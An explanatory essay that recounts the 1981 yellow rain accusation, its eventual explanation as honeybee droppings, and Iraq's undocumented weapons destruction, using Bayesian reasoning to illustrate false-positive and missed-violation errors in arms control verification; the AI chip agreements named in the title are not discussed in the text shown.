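# True explanations disbelieved: yellow rain, Iraq's destroyed weapons and lessons for AI chip agreements

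## Accusations, denials and proof in arms control

Governments that join arms control agreements want to know whether the others are complying, and sometimes one accuses another of cheating. Some of these accusations are wrong, and an innocent explanation that officials had dismissed turns out to be true. This happened with yellow rain and with Iraq's destroyed weapons. Agreements to monitor the chips that train advanced AI systems would face the same problem.

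In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying mold poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia for use against resistance fighters and villagers. The physical evidence included leaves with yellow spots, which refugees attributed to a poison that fell like rain. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, helped work out that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, as recounted in *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). The US government did not withdraw the accusation, and Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, still considered it an open question whether toxin weapons had been used.

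In 2002 and 2003 Iraq said that it had no banned weapons left, and that in 1991 it had itself destroyed the ones inspectors were still asking about. It had done this without inspectors present, which is known as unilateral destruction, and had little evidence to prove it. The United States and Britain did not believe Iraq, and in March 2003 they invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq's account was largely true.

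Governments accused of cheating deny it whether or not they cheated. Moscow denied the yellow rain charge, and on the evidence now public that denial was true. It also denied having a biological weapons programme when it had a massive one, although Meselson and Robinson know of no evidence that the programme extended to trichothecenes, the mold poisons in question. Nobody in 1982 could have told from the wording which denial was true.

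### Two kinds of error

Anyone judging an alleged arms control violation can accuse an innocent party or miss a real violation. According to Tucker, if governments demand very strong evidence before they act, cheats get away with it and the treaty loses credibility, but if they accept weak evidence, they implicate states that did nothing.

An invented example shows why reducing wrongful accusations increases missed violations, and vice versa. Suppose a treaty bans a certain chemical, and inspectors test the soil at 2,100 factories, 100 of which are secretly making it. Their instrument gives a reading from 0 to 100. Of the illegal factories, 90 percent read above 50 and 60 percent read above 70. Pesticide residue sometimes raises the reading at innocent factories, so 10 percent of those read above 50 and 2 percent above 70. If the inspectors accuse every factory that reads above 50, they catch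 90 of the 100 illegal factories and wrongly accuse 200 innocent ones. If they raise the threshold to 70, wrongful accusations fall to 40, but missed violations rise from 10 to 40. Every threshold involves this trade-off because the readings of illegal and innocent factories overlap.

How much should one alarm change an inspector's mind? Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a charge is true with the chance that it is false:

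posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, here 100 guilty factories to 2,000 innocent ones, or 1 to 20. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false. A reading above 50 occurs at 90 percent of guilty factories and 10 percent of innocent ones, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 9 to 20, a probability of guilt of about 31 percent, so an alarm here is more likely false than true even though the instrument is fairly good.

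| Rule for raising the alarm | Cheats missed (of 100) | Innocents accused (of 2,000) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accused factory is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 50 | 10 | 200 | 9 | 31% |
| One reading above 70 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 60% |
| Two independent readings above 50 | 19 | 20 | 81 | 80% |

In the bottom row, two separate readings produce fewer missed cheats and fewer wrongful accusations than the strict single threshold. Better evidence can reduce both errors, whereas moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

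That gain depends on the evidence being independent. Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence could not all be wrong for the same reason. If both readings come from one contaminated jar of soil, the second adds almost nothing. According to Tucker, US analysts of yellow rain thought that no single piece of their evidence was enough on its own but that the pieces together made a coherent whole. Yet the refugees who described the attacks had also, in most cases, gathered the samples, so a mistake about what had fallen from the sky would have affected both the testimony and the samples.

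Under the same rule, if every innocent government denies a charge and 98 in 100 guilty ones do too, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and barely changes the odds of guilt. To change them more, the accused has to offer something that a guilty party would find hard to supply, such as access to a site or records that outsiders can check.

A country's past conduct rightly affects the prior odds that an accusation against it is true. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so there was already some reason to suspect it.

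### Control samples, chain of custody and material balances

In most real cases, the weakest part of the likelihood ratio is its denominator, the probability of seeing the evidence if no violation had occurred. Investigators tend to have a much clearer idea of what a violation would look like than of what innocence would look like.

The usual remedy is a control sample, taken from an unexposed person or place and handled exactly like the suspect samples. It shows what result the test gives when there has been no exposure, which is very important when chemists are looking for tiny traces. Meselson and Robinson list several ways to get a false positive, a result that indicates a violation where there is none. Another substance in the sample can mimic the one the chemist is looking for, material from one run can carry over into the next, and a laboratory that has worked with larger amounts of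 the poison may have traces of it on its glassware. Besides controls, they call for blanks (artificial samples known to be clean) and confirmation by an independent laboratory. The controls must also be comparable to the suspect samples. If a toxin can come from moldy food, blood from people who eat a different diet doesn't show what the blood of a villager who had not been attacked would contain.

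A chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence from its collection to its analysis. Without one, nobody can rule out that someone swapped, altered or contaminated the evidence.

Tucker gives the example of the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, which the United States hit with cruise missiles on 20 August 1998. The Clinton administration said the plant had made the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden's organisation. Its public evidence was little more than a single soil sample that agents had secretly collected near the plant. The sample contained EMPTA, an ingredient in the production of VX. No laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and nobody had verified the chain of custody or taken control samples to rule out an environmental contaminant such as pesticide residue. The chemical may well have been there, but a single unchecked reading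 could not show where it came from, and the administration failed to persuade opinion abroad.

Material balances deal with stocks instead of traces. An inspector adds up what a country made or imported, subtracts what it used, what it destroyed and what inspectors found, and calls the remainder "unaccounted for". Hans Blix gave an example in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* (Blix, 2003), when he headed UNMOVIC, the United Nations body then inspecting Iraq for chemical, biological and missile weapons. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document showed only 13,000 dropped. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

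The missing 1,000 tonnes is a gap between two sets of figures, which either hidden bombs or poor wartime record-keeping could explain. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, warned against jumping to the conclusion that the 1,000 tonnes existed, but added that nobody could rule it out. That June, after the invasion, he said that his inspectors had found no evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes, and that long lists of missing items did not justify concluding that the items existed, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

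### How much proof is enough

Legal systems require different amounts of proof for different purposes, and the same levels are useful in arms control. The lowest is enough evidence for concern, which justifies looking harder even though the charge may well be false. The next is "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil lawsuits, meaning odds better than 1 to 1. The highest is near certainty, the criminal standard, for which courts have no agreed number.

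Tucker argues that the standard of proof should depend on what the accuser means to do. He thinks the civil standard may be enough to express concern publicly or to justify a more intrusive inspection. Evidence meant to persuade other governments to punish a violator should come close to what a criminal trial requires. He doubts that anyone can set hard rules, since judgements about compliance are partly political.

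Acting on a charge makes sense when the odds that it is true, given the evidence, are greater than the harm of a wrongful accusation divided by the harm of a missed violation. If wrongly imposing sanctions would do ten times as much harm as missing a violation, the odds must be better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent. If privately questioning the other government would do a tenth as much harm as missing a violation, odds of 1 to 10 are enough. By this reckoning, the 31 percent alarm in the soil example is a good reason to visit the factory but not to bomb it.

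Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, took the opposite view because of the costs of waiting for proof. He told Tucker in 1996 that the yellow rain evidence may not have been enough to "convict", but that it warranted a public expression of concern to press the Soviet Union and its allies to stop. Waiting for incontrovertible scientific proof, he said, would have put thousands of lives at risk. He argued that in intelligence matters "the world is not a courtroom", and a government has to act on the best evidence it can get. He warned that if the standard is too rigid, no future violator will be penalized.

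Feith is right that when people may be dying, a warning based on incomplete evidence can be the better bet. Tucker also accepts action on humanitarian grounds when the evidence is less than airtight. But he adds a condition that Feith's argument does not meet, which is that the remaining doubt should come from the limits of careful work, not from carelessness. Meselson and his colleagues made the same complaint, writing that US officials had at first bypassed ordinary forensic procedures and had endorsed a hypothesis as a conclusion. Being willing to warn early is no reason to skip a control sample, which costs little and puts no lives at risk. Haig also went beyond voicing concern and announced that the United States had found physical evidence. Tucker thinks this kind of overstatement is common because analysts hedge their findings and policymakers, who want a clear basis for decisions,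 tend to drop the hedges.

Besides being fairer to the accused, a high standard of proof helps governments agree on a response. In *Epidemic Field Investigation* (1992), the physician Peter Barss compared allegations of chemical and biological warfare with ordinary outbreaks of disease. Local health officials often sensibly act on limited, preliminary evidence. Action against a state, however, needs agreement among many governments with different interests, and they are unlikely to agree if the findings look equivocal or politically biased. Barss also noted that the evidence needed depends on the substance. For a known synthetic agent, one well-documented casualty, with the agent recovered in samples, may be enough to support a charge. A poison that also occurs in nature requires much more evidence, because innocent exposure could explain the same result.

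### Who had to prove what

Three legal instruments governed the two main cases, and they put the work of proving in different places.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war. As Barss points out, it does not limit production and has no provisions for investigating or punishing violations. In practice, a government that alleged a breach had to build its own case and persuade others to accept it.

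The 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention went further and banned the weapons themselves. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological or toxin weapons, and must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The burden of proof falls at first on the accuser. Under Article VI, reproduced in United Nations (2004), a member that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and the complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The accused must then cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Soviet Union, the accused in 1981, was a permanent member of the Council and had a veto.

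The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* notes that Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't specify what kind of inquiry the Security Council may start, and that members have never worked out the details. The gap mattered again in 2022, when Russia lodged a complaint about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, treats that complaint as an escalation of a decade-old disinformation campaign. The Convention now has 189 members but still no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. That leaves no agreed way for an honest accuser to have samples tested or for a falsely accused state to clear its name.

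In Iraq's case, the burden of proof fell on the accused. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War, gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all its chemical and biological weapons and of its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to accept on-site inspection and give up the weapons for destruction "under international supervision". The ban on buying Iraqi goods would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. Even destroying the weapons therefore broke the terms if Iraq did it in private.

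In January 2003 Blix said that Iraq had to present banned items for destruction or provide evidence that none remained. Iraqi officials often replied that they should be presumed innocent because there was no evidence against them. Blix answered that UNMOVIC presumed neither guilt nor innocence, and that "presumptions do not solve the problem". In February he conceded that Iraq might find some of the evidence hard to produce, but said that Iraq, not the inspectors, was responsible for finding it.

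A state can convince others that it has disarmed. South Africa chose to give up its nuclear weapons, then worked openly with inspectors for two years until other governments believed it. Iraq, by contrast, told inspectors that it had destroyed all the documents on its biological weapons along with the weapons.

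## The yellow rain accusation of 1981 and its evidence

The Hmong are a highland people of southern China, Vietnam, Laos and Thailand. From 1960 the CIA secretly recruited and supplied a mostly Hmong army in Laos to fight the North Vietnamese and their Lao communist allies. The communists won in 1975, and the Hmong commander, Vang Pao, fled to the United States. Part of his army fought on around Phu Bia, the highest mountain in Laos. According to Tucker, about 40,000 Vietnamese troops stayed in the country and set out with the Lao army to eliminate the holdouts and take revenge on the Hmong for serving the Americans. The Phu Bia stronghold fell in 1978. By 1983 tens of thousands of Hmong had crossed the Mekong River into Thailand, where they lived in refugee camps.

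These refugees had been through real air attacks. Meselson and Robinson list explosives, phosphorus, smoke markers and riot-control agents among the munitions used in Laos and Cambodia at the time. The dispute is over whether aircraft also dropped a lethal poison.

### What the refugees reported

In 1975, relief workers in the camps began hearing stories of poison from the air. On 2 September 1978 the US embassy in Bangkok sent Washington what seems to be its first telegram on the subject. Three refugees had told embassy staff that they saw Hmong die from a gas delivered by small aircraft, in forms including a "blue or yellow spray". The embassy cautioned that this information was raw and unconfirmed.

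In June 1979 a State Department officer and an embassy official interviewed 22 Hmong refugees through interpreters. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that 19 of them described a yellow agent, and two handed over leaves with yellow spots a few millimetres across. That August the *Baltimore Sun* quoted a Hmong soldier who called the substance "yellow rain", probably the first time the phrase appeared in print. In October four US Army medical and toxicology specialists completed 38 more interviews (other accounts give 31 or 43). They brought home pieces of bark, taken from a village rooftop, that had the same kind of yellow spots.

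The Army team wanted first-hand witnesses, so its interpreters screened the volunteers and passed on only those who said they had seen or suffered an attack. This was a reasonable way to learn what an attack was like, but it made the interviews poor evidence of whether one had happened. They left out people from the same places who had noticed nothing, and so had no equivalent of a control sample. The second question on the prepared questionnaire, "Where were you when it happened?", also assumed that there had been an attack.

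The team had also planned to take blood and skin samples. According to the US State Department's *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (1982), the report to Congress that Haig signed the following March, such samples are useful only within six to eight weeks of exposure, and the latest attack anyone described had been in May. The team therefore had to rely on testimony, and concluded that the Hmong had suffered chemical attacks, probably with a nerve agent, a riot-control agent and something it could not identify.

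President Carter's administration found this persuasive and protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979. All three denied the charge. By April 1980 US intelligence agencies had judged that someone had "almost certainly" used lethal agents against the Hmong. They were less sure about Cambodia, which Vietnam had invaded in December 1978. Soldiers of the ousted Khmer Rouge regime made similar claims there, but they were also running a propaganda campaign about chemical weapons. Meanwhile, Army chemists tested many samples for the standard chemical warfare agents and found none.

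### From symptoms to mold poisons

The refugees' symptoms, above all the vomiting of blood, did not fit any known chemical weapon, but Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in the Army's medical intelligence agency at Fort Detrick, Maryland, thought they closely resembled trichothecene poisoning. Trichothecenes stop cells from making proteins, so they do most damage to tissues that grow quickly, such as the skin, the bone marrow and the lining of the gut. Soviet laboratories had studied them since 1944, when bread made from moldy grain killed thousands of people in the Orenburg district. Tucker dates Watson's idea to July 1981, but according to the State Department, analysts had put trichothecenes on their list of suspects in autumn 1980.

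The symptoms were a good reason to test for trichothecenes but weak evidence that anyone had used them. Vomiting, diarrhoea, bleeding and trouble breathing were also likely among sick and wounded people who had fled a war on foot, so these symptoms did little to distinguish poisoning from other causes. Robinson and colleagues later went through the 60 interviews from 1979 and found only two people who had reported the whole set of symptoms. Analysts had otherwise assembled the pattern by combining different people's complaints.

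The first sample to test positive came from Cambodia, not from the Hmong. In March 1981 a Thai army chemical officer gave an American embassy official some vegetation, reportedly from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill. Some had drunk the local water, and others had walked through a place with a strange smell of perfume. Khmer Rouge officials had noticed no spray planes or chemical shells and did not know how anyone could have spread poison there. Henry Wilde, a State Department doctor, crossed the border to examine patients and attributed their illness to chronic malaria or other natural disease, possibly with battle fatigue. The Haig report described the same place as the site of a Vietnamese chemical attack that had killed people.

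In July Watson's agency sent a leaf and stem from this vegetation to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota. It included two other samples, one clean and one spiked with a trichothecene called T-2, and told him nothing about any of the three. He found no toxin in the clean sample and T-2 in the spiked one. In the Cambodian sample he found three trichothecenes: 109 parts per million of nivalenol, 59 of deoxynivalenol and 3 of T-2.

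The blind test was good practice, and it showed that Mirocha's method could tell a clean plant from a poisoned one, though not how the poison had got onto the leaf. Mirocha thought the mixture was too unusual and the levels too high to be natural. But trichothecenes come from molds, and the Army laboratory had sent Watson the leaf with a note that it had "mold and other biological growth" on it.

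### The decision to go public

Robinson and colleagues quote declassified US government documents that show how this one result led to a public accusation in less than a month.

On 17 August 1981 Watson reported the Minnesota result to the other intelligence agencies in a secret message, and they began discussing how to corroborate it.

On 31 August the office of Richard Burt, who headed the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, telephoned Watson and asked her to prepare the message for public release. She and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised", because nobody had done corroborative tests. According to her memorandum of that day, they gave way because the news "would break anyway with or without our permission". Burt also wrote to Haig that day, saying that the administration had to be ready to move quickly so that people would see it was on top of events. A Pentagon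 memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, *Chemical Warfare Attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (1981), mentioned that Haig was planning a press release.

By 3 September Burt was more worried about timing than about a leak. He advised Haig to keep the result from the press for the moment, to avoid spoiling "our strategy for securing the maximum impact from this issue". On 11 September Haig told President Reagan about the finding and said he would announce it in Berlin two days later.

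On 13 September, in West Berlin, Haig told the Berlin Press Association that the United States had physical evidence from Southeast Asia containing "abnormally high levels of three potent mycotoxins", poisons he said were "not indigenous to the region". That evidence was the one leaf and stem sample. On 20 September, a week after the speech, Watson's agency received nine background samples of plants, soil, water and grain from near the Cambodian site. These could help show whether the toxins occurred there naturally. Mirocha found no trichothecenes in them.

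US officials later said that the announcement had rested on much more than one sample. That is fair for the general claim that someone was using lethal chemicals, which intelligence agencies had believed since 1980. But the new charge was about toxins, and the only evidence for it was the leaf and the resemblance between symptoms.

Proper corroboration would have taken about a year. The Army's own chemists began developing a method for detecting trichothecenes that October and did not consider it reliable until October 1982. Even if the administration could not wait that long, it could have said that one laboratory had found toxins in one sample and that others were checking. Burt's memoranda suggest that it didn't because a preliminary result would have had much less impact.

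### The case at its strongest

In November Burt told Congress about further positive samples. The most striking was a yellow powder that a Hmong villager had scraped off a rock in Laos after an alleged attack on 13 March 1981. Mirocha measured about 150 parts per million of T-2 in it, nearly 50 times the level on the Cambodian leaf. The molds that make trichothecenes don't grow on rock or in water, so these samples seemed to rule out a natural source. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, then found trichothecenes in a yellow powder that an ABC News team had brought back from Thailand. He also found polyethylene glycol, a synthetic compound that a weapon maker might add to help the poison spread. His result mattered because it came from a second laboratory. All four positive results in the Haig report had come from Mirocha's laboratory, so a single fault there could have produced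 them all.

The Haig report of March 1982 brought everything together. It gave these totals, treating the numbers of deaths as minimums:

| Country | Period | Alleged attacks | Alleged deaths | Samples positive for trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | 1975–81 | 261 | 6,504 | 2 |
| Cambodia | 1978–81 | 124 | 981 | 2, from the same site |
| Afghanistan | 1979–81 | 47 | 3,042 | 0 |

In November 1982 Haig's successor, George Shultz, issued *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan: An Update* (US State Department, 1982). It reported further attacks up to that year, trichothecenes in the blood, urine and tissue of alleged victims, and traces of these toxins on Soviet gas masks from Afghanistan. Together the two reports list about 400 alleged attacks in Southeast Asia, nearly two-thirds of them in Laos.

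The Haig report also cited a Lao pilot who defected in 1979 and said that he had fired "smoke" rockets at Hmong villages on missions meant to "wipe out the reactionary H'Mong people". The warheads fitted more loosely than ordinary ones. His commanders told him to fire from higher than usual and to keep the missions secret, and a doctor examined him afterwards. He had concluded for himself that the smoke was poisonous. The report left out doubts about this that the Bangkok embassy had sent to Washington by telegram in January 1981, more than a year earlier. A US Air Force major had conducted a second interrogation and thought it very unlikely that the rockets contained a chemical agent, partly because a gas attack would have required some attention to the wind. According to the telegram, the weapon may instead have been a round that scatters small metal darts.

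Inside the government, much of the case rested on secret intelligence. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Use of Toxins and Other Lethal Chemicals in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (1982), an estimate that the intelligence agencies agreed on that February, drew on satellite photographs, defectors and Lao military messages. Analysts had evidence that Soviet chemical specialists had inspected Lao weapons stores, and they had found military activity at the time and place of every alleged attack in Cambodia. That activity is weak evidence of an attack with poison, because most of the reports came from provinces with constant fighting, where analysts would have found military activity whether or not anyone had used poison. They found direct and specific support for only 28 of the 124 Cambodian incidents.

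The strongest evidence in the estimate was a pair of Lao army reports from May 1981. In the first, local people said that a helicopter had dropped poison on the village of Na Nhao. In the second, the army confirmed that an aircraft had spread toxic chemicals there and that many villagers were sick. The reports came from the accused side's own soldiers, who had no motive to invent them. According to the Haig report, which apparently describes the same village, the soldiers were convinced by "small yellow grains" they saw spread around it. They may have drawn the same conclusion as the refugees from the same yellow material, in which case their report was not independent confirmation.

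The estimate listed trichothecenes as "confirmed" in Laos and Cambodia. It was more careful about the Soviet role, describing a Soviet origin for the toxins as "the one hypothesis that best fits all the evidence". It acknowledged that the evidence was not scientific proof but found the case "thoroughly convincing". The Haig report, published seven weeks later, called the conclusion that the weapons were Soviet "inescapable".

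For a while the charge had wide support. The British, French and Canadian governments endorsed it, although Australia was openly sceptical. By September 1983 the Congressional Research Service (1983) was listing the questions the charge raised for Congress, including whether to abandon arms control talks with a government that might not keep any agreement.

### The Soviet reply and the UN investigation

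The Soviet Union rejected the charge each time the United States raised it, and eventually offered its own explanation. According to Tucker, the Soviet theory was that the US Air Force had stripped large areas of Vietnam with herbicides and napalm during the war and then seeded them with elephant grass. Toxin-producing molds had then flourished on the grass, according to the theory, and the wind had carried their spores into Laos and Cambodia. Scientists thought this far-fetched, and it made the Soviet government look as if it had something to hide. The idea that the toxins might have a natural source in the region was worth considering, but it was part of an accusation against the United States that few people could take seriously. The Soviet government may have had no better explanation to offer. If the yellow spots were bee droppings, it was in no better position than the US government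 to identify them.

The accused governments could have offered investigators access. In December 1980 the UN General Assembly had voted by 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to investigate the reports. A Group of Experts led by an Egyptian general, Ezmat Ezz, took on the work, but Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan all kept it out. In November 1981 the group went to Thailand instead, where it interviewed refugees and collected samples, but it did not have time to analyse the samples before its first report was due. The Assembly gave it another year.

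Barry Erlick, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, was convinced that the Soviets had used toxins. He thought they had run little risk because they could block the UN investigation, and that they had learned they could use such weapons with impunity as long as the victims were not Westerners. A government using toxins would certainly have kept the UN experts out, but so might one that was bombing villages with ordinary weapons and did not want foreigners to watch. The experts could therefore infer little from the refusal, and they were left with the same kind of refugee testimony that the Americans had started from. In their final report, in December 1982, they wrote that they could not say the allegations "had been proven", but that they could not disregard circumstantial evidence that someone might have used a toxic chemical "in some instances".

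## How the yellow spots were identified as bee feces

While chemists searched the yellow samples for traces of poison, American laboratories ran various tests from 1979 to the beginning of 1982, but nobody in the US government worked out what the samples mostly consisted of. Robinson and colleagues point out that even the samples that tested positive for trichothecenes contained less than a few hundredths of a percent of them.

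In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, put a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was almost entirely pollen. Meselson said in the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* that the scientist was a beekeeper and knew what pollen looked like. Porton had about 30 yellow samples by then or soon afterwards, and all were the same. Scientists in Australia, Thailand and Canada made the discovery independently, and laboratories in the United States, France and Sweden confirmed it. Meselson and Robinson count at least 100 spots and powders from alleged attacks that were examined under a microscope, and all were mainly pollen.

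Meselson said in *The Search for Yellow Rain*, a 1986 interview in Arms Control Today, that a single spot contained about a million grains of pollen. The concentration hardly varied between samples, and it was thousands of times too high to be contamination from the stray pollen found on most things outdoors.

### A "clever mixture"

The public learned of the pollen ten months later, on 29 November 1982, when Emory Sarver, who led the US Army's analysis of yellow rain, mentioned it at a press briefing on the Shultz report. The next day Gary Crocker, a State Department intelligence officer who was defending the accusation, told reporters that the pollen was the kind a honeybee would take from flowers, not the kind carried by wind. This was the first public link between yellow rain and bees.

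Crocker and Sharon Watson, the toxicologist who had first suggested trichothecenes, thought the pollen was part of the weapon. Watson said the agent landed wet, and a solvent carried the toxins through the skin. She said it then dried into a pollen-like dust that people could kick up and inhale, with grains the right size to stay in the lungs. She called the agent a "very clever, clever mixture". In December Kenneth Adelman, the deputy US representative to the United Nations, told a General Assembly committee that there was good evidence that commercially produced pollen was being used as a carrier.

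This theory accounted for the pollen, but it also had testable consequences, including that dried spots should turn into dust. Meselson considered it physically impossible for wind to raise a breathable aerosol from a congealed spot, and the samples showed no tendency to disperse. This evidence alone was not decisive, because he and his colleagues also described some older deposits as powdery.

The plants that the pollen came from were a bigger problem for the theory that the spots came from a Soviet weapon. Meselson obtained samples from Australian and Canadian government scientists and took them to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, who was already examining other samples for the Army. Using an electron microscope, she had found by mid-April 1983 that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same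 mixture of pollen types, even on the same leaf or rock. If a Soviet factory had mixed pollen in bulk and an aircraft had sprayed it from a tank, neighbouring spots should have had much the same mixture.

Officials kept the theory anyway. In January 1984 *Chemical & Engineering News* quoted an official who spoke of bee-pollen collecting facilities near a Soviet chemical weapons site. When someone asked John Hawes, a deputy assistant secretary of state, why every sample contained pollen, he replied, "I have no idea how the Soviets produce this stuff." His answer may have been honest, but it meant no discovery about the pollen could count against the theory any more.

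### From pollen to bees

On 15 and 16 April 1983, Meselson and a colleague from MIT brought 35 government and university specialists together for a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants included Crocker, Sarver and Joseph Rosen, the Rutgers chemist who had reported toxins in the ABC News powder. By the end, it seemed clear from the results of Nowicke and the Canadian pollen expert David Jarzen that the material was natural and that bees were involved, but nobody could say how. Meselson later thought the participants may not have realised that pollen is still recognisable after a bee has digested it.

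As the workshop ended, Peter Ashton, a Harvard botanist, suggested calling Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Ashton and Meselson told him by telephone that the spots were yellow, full of pollen, 2 to 5 millimetres across, and said to fall like rain. Seeley concluded that they were bee feces. In 2019 Meselson instead recalled that the workshop's best guess had been the vomit of poisoned bees, and that he and Ashton had thought of feces a couple of days later, after noticing yellow spots on their car windows. But he had credited Seeley in his accounts from 1986 and 2008, and the 2008 account cites a telephone call on 16 April, so the earlier version is probably right.

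Seeley, Meselson and their colleagues presented the idea at a scientific meeting in Detroit on 31 May. Their handout survives with a letter from Meselson to Fred Dyer, a bee researcher working in India (Meselson 1983). It lists ten observations that bee droppings would explain and five that they would not. The five include the reports of toxins in the yellow samples and in people's blood, and the refugees' accounts of illness and of yellow rain after aircraft had passed. The handout concludes only that it was "possible" that yellow rain was bee excrement. Administration officials derided the suggestion, although it was easy to test, unlike the carrier theory.

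The first authentic Asian honeybee droppings Meselson had came from Dyer. *Origin of Yellow Rain* (Ashton, Meselson and colleagues, 1983) reported that 43 of these droppings had an average diameter of 3.3 millimetres, compared with 3.2 for 25 yellow spots from an alleged attack in Laos. Both kinds of spot occasionally contained bee hairs. This was encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the yellow spots were bee feces, because a sprayed liquid might also leave spots of that size, and if the Soviets had used pollen gathered by bees, a few hairs could have come with it.

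A better test was to check whether the pollen grains still contained protein. Sarver thought the weapon might have been made with pollen that beekeepers had collected by putting a net across the entrance to a nest. Pollen collected this way keeps its protein, whereas a bee that eats pollen digests the protein and excretes the empty shells. When Meselson's group treated the yellow rain samples with a dye that turns protein blue, the grains did not stain. Tests on the ABC News powder also showed hollow shells. The carrier theory could therefore be true only if the Soviet Union had made the weapon with pollen that bees had already digested.

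The kinds of pollen matched too. Southeast Asia has about 100,000 species of flowering plants, but the samples contained only a few types of pollen, the ones that the giant Asian honeybee, *Apis dorsata*, collects. Government investigators in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France and Sweden also compared the yellow samples with the feces of wild Asian honeybees and could not tell them apart.

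### The showers in Thailand

None of this explained why the spots fell like rain. Friends told Meselson that bees defecate one by one, which would produce a few drips but no shower. In cold countries, however, a whole colony may fly out to defecate on the first warm day after winter, because honeybees almost never defecate in the nest. The Asian tropics have no such winter, and entomologists did not know whether bees there ever defecated together. Meselson asked Dyer about this in a letter in September 1983.

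In March 1984 he and Seeley went to Thailand to find out, working with Pongthep Akratanakul, a Thai honeybee expert. They laid out metre-square sheets of white paper in clearings in Khao Yai National Park and checked them from time to time. Eventually they found that many spots had appeared at once.

Near Chiang Mai, the scientists stood directly under a shower of bee feces. Great numbers of bees suddenly left their nests, and for about five minutes their droppings fell at about 200 spots per square metre. The shower covered an acre or more, and one acre at that density would have received about 800,000 spots. The spots looked just like the ones refugees had handed in. The bees were flying too high for the scientists to see or hear them easily. Pringle reported that April, in the newspaper article *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, that one dropping hit Meselson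 in the middle of the forehead.

A joint team from the US State and Defense Departments had been working in Thailand since November 1983. It had already attributed four yellow-spot incidents near the Cambodian border to insects or another natural cause, partly because the affected areas were small and it found no trace of an explosive device. In April 1984 the team went into the field with Akratanakul to check the scientists' discovery, and a shower fell on its doctor and its Hmong interpreter. The team telegraphed to Washington that the bees passed 40 to 50 feet overhead at about 20 miles an hour and were "seen only with difficulty". This confirmation was valuable because the observers worked for the government that had made the accusation. Pringle reported that an unnamed State Department official now accepted that bees might account for some of the samples.

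Later research suggested that tropical bees, which have no winter to synchronise them, defecate en masse to keep their larvae from overheating. Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018) describes a 1989 study in which a Canadian and a Malaysian scientist weighed hundreds of bees before and after flights. The bees lost about 20 percent of their weight, which reduces the heat they give off, and the mass flights were most frequent on warm days.

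People who lived near these bees often did not recognise their droppings. Chester Mirocha, the Minnesota scientist who had reported the toxins, maintained that the Hmong generally would recognise them. Seeley, Nowicke, Meselson and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin replied in a letter to Scientific American (1986) that, if so, the Hmong must have been deceiving investigators on a massive scale since 1979. Evidence from Thailand went against Mirocha's claim. Of 39 Hmong who were shown bee feces on leaves, only one man suggested insect droppings, and he then changed his mind and agreed with two men beside him who said it was chemical warfare. Even Akratanakul told the American team that in all his years of work he had never noticed such deposits before the controversy began. Meselson later showed some spotted leaves over lunch to two Harvard professors who were insect experts, and neither knew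 what the spots were.

### The same mistake in China and India

Chinese scientists had solved a very similar puzzle before Haig made his accusation. In August and September 1976, sticky drops fell on many parts of Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast. The showers usually lasted a few minutes and covered up to an acre, sometimes much more, and the drops dried into yellowish spots a few millimetres across. Local people called this "yellow rain". Some believed aircraft had sprayed poison, and would not touch food or water that might have been exposed to it.

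Scientists from Nanjing University examined residents and local medical records but found no unusual illness. They also analyzed the drops chemically and found nothing unusual. They then looked at the drops under a microscope, saw concentrated pollen from local plants, and concluded that the drops were feces from mass flights of honeybees. They published this in a Chinese science journal in 1977. Western investigators learned of it only in 1983, when a British academic pointed it out to officials at Porton Down.

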